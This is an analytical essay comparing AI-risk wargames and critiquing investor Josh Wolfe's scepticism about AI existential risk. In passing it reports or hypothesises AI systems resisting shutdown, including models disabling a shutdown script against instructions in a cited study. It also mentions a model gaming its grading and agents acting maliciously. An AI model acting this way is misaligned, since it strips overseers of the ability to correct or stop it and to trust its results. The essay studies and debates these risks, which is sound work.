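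RAND set the robot scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and the events it describes have not happened so far. That doesn't count against the exercise. Rich Girven, who worked on the virus scenario, says in a newsletter article that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness." RAND isn't fully independent of the existential-risk movement. Its donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have also funded a good deal of work on existential risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

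### What the players can't see

The table compares the four designs, using "Robot Insurgency" as the example from RAND.

| | No Man's Land | DeepFaked and DeepSixed | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who plays** | Five AI chief executives and three Washington officials | 54 people from government, business and nonprofits | Two governments and two technology companies | The president's security advisers |
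| **Can AI act against its makers?** | Not in Lux's description | No, people use it as a weapon | Yes, if a deployed system is unsafe | Yes, and it already has |
| **What does losing mean?** | Angry voters, a struggling company or a weaker country | Missed threats and false alarms | A rival wins, or everyone loses | The exercise has no formal loser |
| **Can it end in irreversible catastrophe?** | Not in Lux's description | No | Yes | One may be under way, but play stops first |
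| **What remedy does it teach?** | Bargaining over tradeoffs | Sharing information early | Early cooperation and agreements that each side can verify | Tracing attacks, backups, shutdown plans and a line to Beijing |

The remedies differ largely because the designers gave their players different problems. An executive in "No Man's Land" can learn a lot about selling AI to the Pentagon, and also that safety work slows a company down. But the executive won't see a safety failure that no later election or budget can repair. Someone who played only this game might reasonably conclude that AI policy is a matter of striking a good deal.

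Intelligence Rising has almost the opposite problem. Its designers left out small companies because, in early versions, teams without advanced AI research rarely changed the outcome. They now admit that this misses startups and firms that release open models, which have turned out to be important. The game also makes safety depend on a single decision to deploy, whereas a real company can release a system to a few customers, find a fault and withdraw it. Anyone who thinks ordinary trial and error will keep AI safe would object, with some justification, that the game allows very little of it.

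"Robot Insurgency" begins after the important decisions about building the AI have been made. No player runs the company that made the agents or can refuse to release them. The advisers therefore ask for better defenses, which is sensible once an attack has begun. If RAND had started the story a year earlier, the advisers might have asked for testing rules or a delay instead.

How these games treat open-source AI depends heavily on the designer's starting point. "No Man's Land" presents the choice between open and proprietary technology as a tradeoff, and gives the leading advocate of openness a sympathetic life story. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, list open-sourcing advanced technology among the ways a powerful company could increase the danger to everyone, though neither game tests which view is right.

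None of these games can be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, because the designers decide whether it can happen and, in Intelligence Rising, roughly what the odds are. A hundred evenings of "No Man's Land" without an extinction, or a run of bad rolls at Cambridge, would therefore not be evidence about the real risk.

The games are better at showing what people do once they have a particular job, goal and deadline, though even there the evidence is thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe players often leave humbler about planning and with a stronger sense of how quickly AI could change the world, but they say this is only an impression from talking to players during and just after games. They have begun a separate study using surveys and interviews.

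Changing one rule at a time would teach designers more than comparing whole games. Crichton could add to "No Man's Land" a small chance that an unsafe system escapes its maker's control, then see whether the five chief executives spend more on safety. Intelligence Rising could continue for several more turns after the first deployment, so that a company that waits still has something to gain. If teams still refused to wait, the finding from the 43 games would be much more worrying.

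## Why does Wolfe doubt that AI threatens human survival, and do his reasons hold?

Wolfe doubts that AI threatens human survival mainly because he believes that machines have no wish to rule people and that open competition can correct the mistakes people make with them. He explained this to Crichton in a podcast, Lux Capital's *Techno-Pragmatism*, recorded at the end of November 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. The board had complained that he lacked candor, but Crichton saw the firing as a clash between people who feared AI and people who wanted it sooner.

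Wolfe argues well against the possibility of monopoly but much less well against the possibility of catastrophe. His later letters to investors also undercut part of what he told Crichton.

### Between the accelerator and the brake

Techno-pragmatism is Lux's name for a position between two camps. Effective accelerationists want to develop technology as fast as possible. Their opponents invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly catastrophic activity should wait until someone shows it to be safe. Wolfe calls both positions absurd. He says accelerationists ignore the human consequences of technology, and that part of the movement's appeal is belonging to a tribe online. In the *Lux Q3 2023 Report*, the letter behind the podcast, he predicted that people won't cure every disease, live forever or "hold hands and live in perfect peace."

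Wolfe wants restraint to come from error correction, in which critics and competitors find and fix mistakes without government rules. He compares this to driving with a seatbelt and mirrors, but the comparison works against him because federal law has required seatbelts in new American cars since 1968. On policy, he is closer to the accelerationists than his label suggests. He shares their opposition to AI regulation and their fear that China or Russia will get ahead, and differs mostly in expecting less from the future.

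### Machines without ambition

Wolfe takes his view of machines from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He argues that people try to dominate each other because they compete for status and money, while machines don't compete for either and follow incentives their developers choose. "It's not machines that want to dominate," Wolfe said. "It's humans." He placed himself in LeCun's camp only "at the moment." *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling fears of AI overblown in a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference.

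Wolfe is right that nobody has good reason to expect envy or vanity from software, but existential-risk researchers don't need to assume either. Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a warehouse as cheaply as possible. The system can't do that once someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable planner has a reason to prevent the switch-off, whether or not it feels anything about its owners. Extra money and computers would also help it achieve its goal. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) compares this danger with the way people have wiped out other species without malice, because it was convenient.

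Experiments offer some support for both sides. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave AI models simple tasks and let them discover that a script was about to shut down their computer. Some models disabled the script to finish their tasks, up to 97 percent of the time in certain versions of the test. Some did so despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the test and found a more mundane explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions. When the two researchers stated plainly that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared.

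More recent evidence is also mixed. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, but adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

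Wolfe can fairly take this as a sign that people can still manage current systems, but it is weaker support for the general claim. A model can game its grading without any ambition, by following the incentive its developers gave it in a way they didn't intend.

Crichton raised a different problem, from Giuliano da Empoli's novel *The Wizard of the Kremlin*. A dictator could command robots that never rebel and that carry out his orders to the end. If Wolfe is right that people crave domination and machines simply obey, this problem is worse, because AI is then most useful to the people who most want to dominate others.

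### When the computer refuses

Wolfe thinks the real danger is denial, meaning that a closed system refuses to do what its user asks. His solution is competition, so that if ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can try Anthropic's model, then Grok, which he says will probably agree. He especially wants open models, which people can obtain, inspect and run themselves. LeCun has a similar worry. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else."

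Wolfe is inconsistent about how bad it would be to be denied access to AI. He first says that a dominant closed system without competitors would endanger humanity, then describes being locked out as a bureaucratic nuisance rather than "a global existential one." Perhaps he means that competition reduces the danger to a nuisance. Even so, a serious risk of monopoly doesn't make losing control of AI less likely.

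The United States ran something close to a test of denial in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both events.

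Customers who had a second supplier were clearly better off than those who relied on Anthropic alone, as Wolfe would expect. But here the refusal came from the government, which put pressure on two competitors within weeks. Having more American companies with closed models would offer only limited protection against that. A copy of an open model on a user's own computer would have been much harder to withdraw.

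Existential-risk researchers fear open models for the same reason. Some refusals protect other people from the person asking. Suppose ten companies each refuse 95 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, independently of one another. Someone who tries all ten will get help about 40 percent of the time. With an open model, a user may not need to try several companies. Nielsen describes how a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open language model, for a few hundred dollars, to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus.

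Wolfe's 2023 letter presents Hugging Face, a Lux portfolio company, as a place where researchers around the world can correct errors in AI models. They can do this, which is a real advantage over models that outsiders never see, but the same access also lets people remove safeguards.

Error correction also requires that people survive the error. Wolfe's favorite example of error correction is Peter Mitchell, a biochemist whose theory of how cells produce energy met years of disbelief before it won him a Nobel Prize. Science could recover from being wrong about Mitchell. Nielsen's example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would do nothing. They learned of the mistake from the explosion, which exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Eight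 years earlier, physicists had calculated that such a bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. If they had been wrong, no experiment could have safely corrected them.

Wolfe's best argument is that companies release AI in stages, so people can learn from small failures before large ones happen. This holds if early failures resemble later ones and someone is willing to stop the release when they appear. A system that behaves well only while people can still switch it off would give no early warning.

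### A vaccine for every virus

Crichton pressed Wolfe on the hardest case for open systems, in which someone downloads the design for Ebola, prints the virus at home and starts an epidemic. Wolfe called this a "low probability, super high consequence event" and said the answer to dangerous knowledge is protective knowledge. Foundations, governments and startups would develop countermeasures, as vaccine makers had done against Covid-19. He was "very optimistic" that they could neutralize any identified threat.

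Covid only partly supports Wolfe's argument. Scientists designed a vaccine within days, as he says, but by the time Western regulators authorized one in December 2020, the disease had killed about 1.5 million people. Someone designing a virus could also make one that spreads faster or kills more often than Covid. Nielsen objects that defending against a new threat often requires a whole society to coordinate, and that institutions move more slowly than laboratories.

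In software, repair can lag far behind discovery. A critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to software maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4 percent of these flaws were marked as fixed.

Wolfe could point out that most unrepaired flaws do no harm. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady while the total has more than doubled in a year. But that means the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, to at least 1,400 of the more than 100,000 recorded by mid-November. Society can cope with that many exploited software flaws in a year, but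 it might not cope with even one engineered pandemic.

By late 2025 Wolfe seemed more worried. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025), he wrote that AI models, open-source genetic design and better manufacturing were lowering the barrier to biological weapons. A few malicious people with modest skills might soon be able to do what had once required hundreds of specialists in a national laboratory. He concluded that defense would fail unless countermeasures developed as fast as threats. This is his clearest change of view on AI danger, though he kept the same remedy. His argument also implies that openness, his cure for denial, contributes to a grave threat.

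Lux acted on the worry, and put Wolfe's motto into practice, by helping to found Valthos, a biodefense company. OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux invested $30 million in it, according to OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* quotes its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, warning that "we're running out of time."

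Wolfe's letter for the first quarter of 2026 makes it even harder to be confident in countermeasures. In it, he argues that building is slow and expensive while destruction is "fast, cheap, unilateral and total." He calculates that Ukraine may need $72 million of interceptors to stop six Russian missiles worth $15 million. The gap is wider against Iran, with about $3 billion of interceptors used against $100 million of munitions in each wave. Wolfe was writing about wars, but if attackers generally have this advantage, he needs to explain why biology would be different.

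He might find one in the same letter. Israel's new laser, Iron Beam, destroys incoming weapons for $2 to $5 a shot, so invention can sometimes make defense cheaper than attack. A cheap way to clean indoor air might do the same for pandemics. Nielsen, who finds guardrails on AI models flimsy, also wants defenses in the wider world, and his example is fire. Matches can't be trained to be safe, and Americans were instead spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, including on alarms and better materials. Their governments also enforce fire codes.

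### What caution costs

Wolfe's most persuasive point is that a rule that slows AI may also kill people, by delaying treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. He adds that one of the patients who dies might have been a brilliant researcher whose discoveries would have led to more. People who call for a pause sometimes write as if waiting did no harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause delays treatments that would have saved two million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. That is a small reduction, and counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller. But the pause might not reduce the risk, because a country could lose its lead to a less careful rival, or researchers could learn nothing useful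 in the meantime.

In his 2025 interview with Farnam Street, Wolfe compared countries that restrict AI with armies whose rules of engagement put them at a disadvantage. The comparison supports having no rules, but it equally supports an agreement that also binds rivals, though such an agreement would be hard to get. He also treats precaution as all or nothing, but a rule that makes companies screen orders for dangerous DNA would delay very few cancer drugs.

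### Companies as their own police

Wolfe told Crichton that AI companies should regulate themselves, as he thinks search and software companies largely did. Even monopolies don't worry him much, because by the time antitrust lawyers arrive, a competitor is usually "waiting in the wings."

Competition may bring better prices, but it won't necessarily make AI safer. In his letter for the third quarter of 2025, Wolfe himself called the leading AI companies "individually rational yet collectively irrational." He meant that each was chasing the whole market, so together they would spend far too much on data centers. The same reasoning applies to safety, since a company that holds back can lose the race, as in Intelligence Rising.

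Some people who have worked at AI companies believe the threat is real. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone (Fortune, 2026).

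There are reasons to be wary of such warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending billions to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. It also notes that the laboratories see their models well before the public does, so their employees may be better informed than outsiders as well as less impartial. But Wolfe has reason to prefer outside checks to self-regulation whether he thinks the companies are sincere or exaggerating to sell products.

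### Twenty watts

By 2026 Wolfe was also calm about AI because he wasn't very impressed by language models. In his May letter, he compared the 600 megawatts needed to train a leading model with the human brain's 20 watts. He wrote that a toddler begins to speak after about 100,000 words, while a model needs 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, "to do something meaningfully less impressive." He added that engineers can build models that beat last year's benchmarks but can't build a fly. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q2 2025 Report* (2025), he had complained that AI agents couldn't reliably book a flight. He calculated that an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without error only about 60 percent of the time.

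The arithmetic is correct, but agents have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that in December 2026 Anthropic also posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

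Wolfe may still be right that brains are far more efficient than current AI and that future AI should imitate them. Lux has put money behind that view by incubating Flourish, a company trying to build such systems. But efficiency has little to do with danger. A machine that wastes electricity can still design a virus, and if Flourish succeeds, capable AI will run in many more places and be harder to switch off.

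### Ten percent and twenty-five percent

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, and estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question covered all causes, not just AI. Some respondents thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction itself below 10 percent.

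The organizers had invited people who already worked on these dangers, so the median is a poor guide to what experts in general believe. Other estimates vary just as widely. Axios lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10 to 25 percent, and the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent. LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent but admits that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

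The summit's attendees were also less preoccupied with AI taking over than Wolfe might expect. When asked where their community should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On balance, they wanted slightly less effort spent on the risk of AI itself seizing power. Wolfe worries about dictators and closed systems, so he has more in common with the attendees than his dismissal of AI doom suggests.

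He also accepts their way of reasoning. In a June 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, he called the effective altruism movement "rational" for looking at low-probability, high-magnitude events where a little money might do a lot of good. The European crisis to which he gives a 10 percent chance is such an event. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people carries the same expected death toll as a 10 percent chance of killing 800 million, which is more than the population of Europe. Wolfe has never put a number on the risk from AI, but to set it aside on these terms, he would have to think it very small or think that nobody can usefully reduce it.

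Wolfe has some grounds for treating food shortages and AI extinction differently. Food shortages have brought down governments before, and he can trace how a blocked strait would keep fertilizer from farms and leave fields without crops. No AI has ever caused an extinction, and anyone who acts on every frightening but very unlikely story will soon run out of money. But the lack of precedent is a weak reason for doubt from an investor who prides himself on believing in things before others understand them.

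A better explanation may be the view he gave Garfinkle when discussing the European crisis, that "life will always continue to get better because of technology" while people remain envious and vain. Someone who believes this can easily imagine a strongman ruining Europe but will struggle to imagine a technology ruining everything. Wolfe asks how every company will fail, but by saying "always" he rules out in advance that technology as a whole could.

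### What Lux stands to gain

Lux's investments fit Wolfe's opinions closely. Hugging Face, one of those investments, would lose business if governments restricted open models. Slowing military AI in Washington could also hurt a portfolio that includes "several billion dollars worth of investments across aerospace and defense," according to Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2025 Report*. Wolfe calls it a moral imperative for "good actors" to build superior weapons that deter bad actors. He may well believe this, but as an early investor in Anduril, he also stands to profit from it.

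Whether Wolfe's arguments about viruses and monopolies are sound doesn't depend on who profits from them, and his opponents have interests too. Closed companies could gain from rules that burden open competitors, and researchers who study catastrophe need donors to take it seriously. Lux's own interests are also mixed. Valthos will do better if governments fear AI-made diseases, and in 2025 Wolfe wrote of open and closed AI companies that "smart money may own both sides."

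He has softened on closed models in other ways. In the ChinaTalk interview he wanted the world to use American models, "open-source or closed," rather than Chinese ones that won't discuss Tiananmen Square. That is reasonable, but it differs from his 2023 position, when he saw closed AI as the danger and wanted openness to address it.

Lux's financial interest matters most where Wolfe offers assurances instead of evidence. Readers can check his missile prices and his arithmetic about unreliable agents, but they have to trust him when he says that companies will do "the right thing" or that science will find a countermeasure in time. Because he invests in AI companies, his word is not enough to support either claim.
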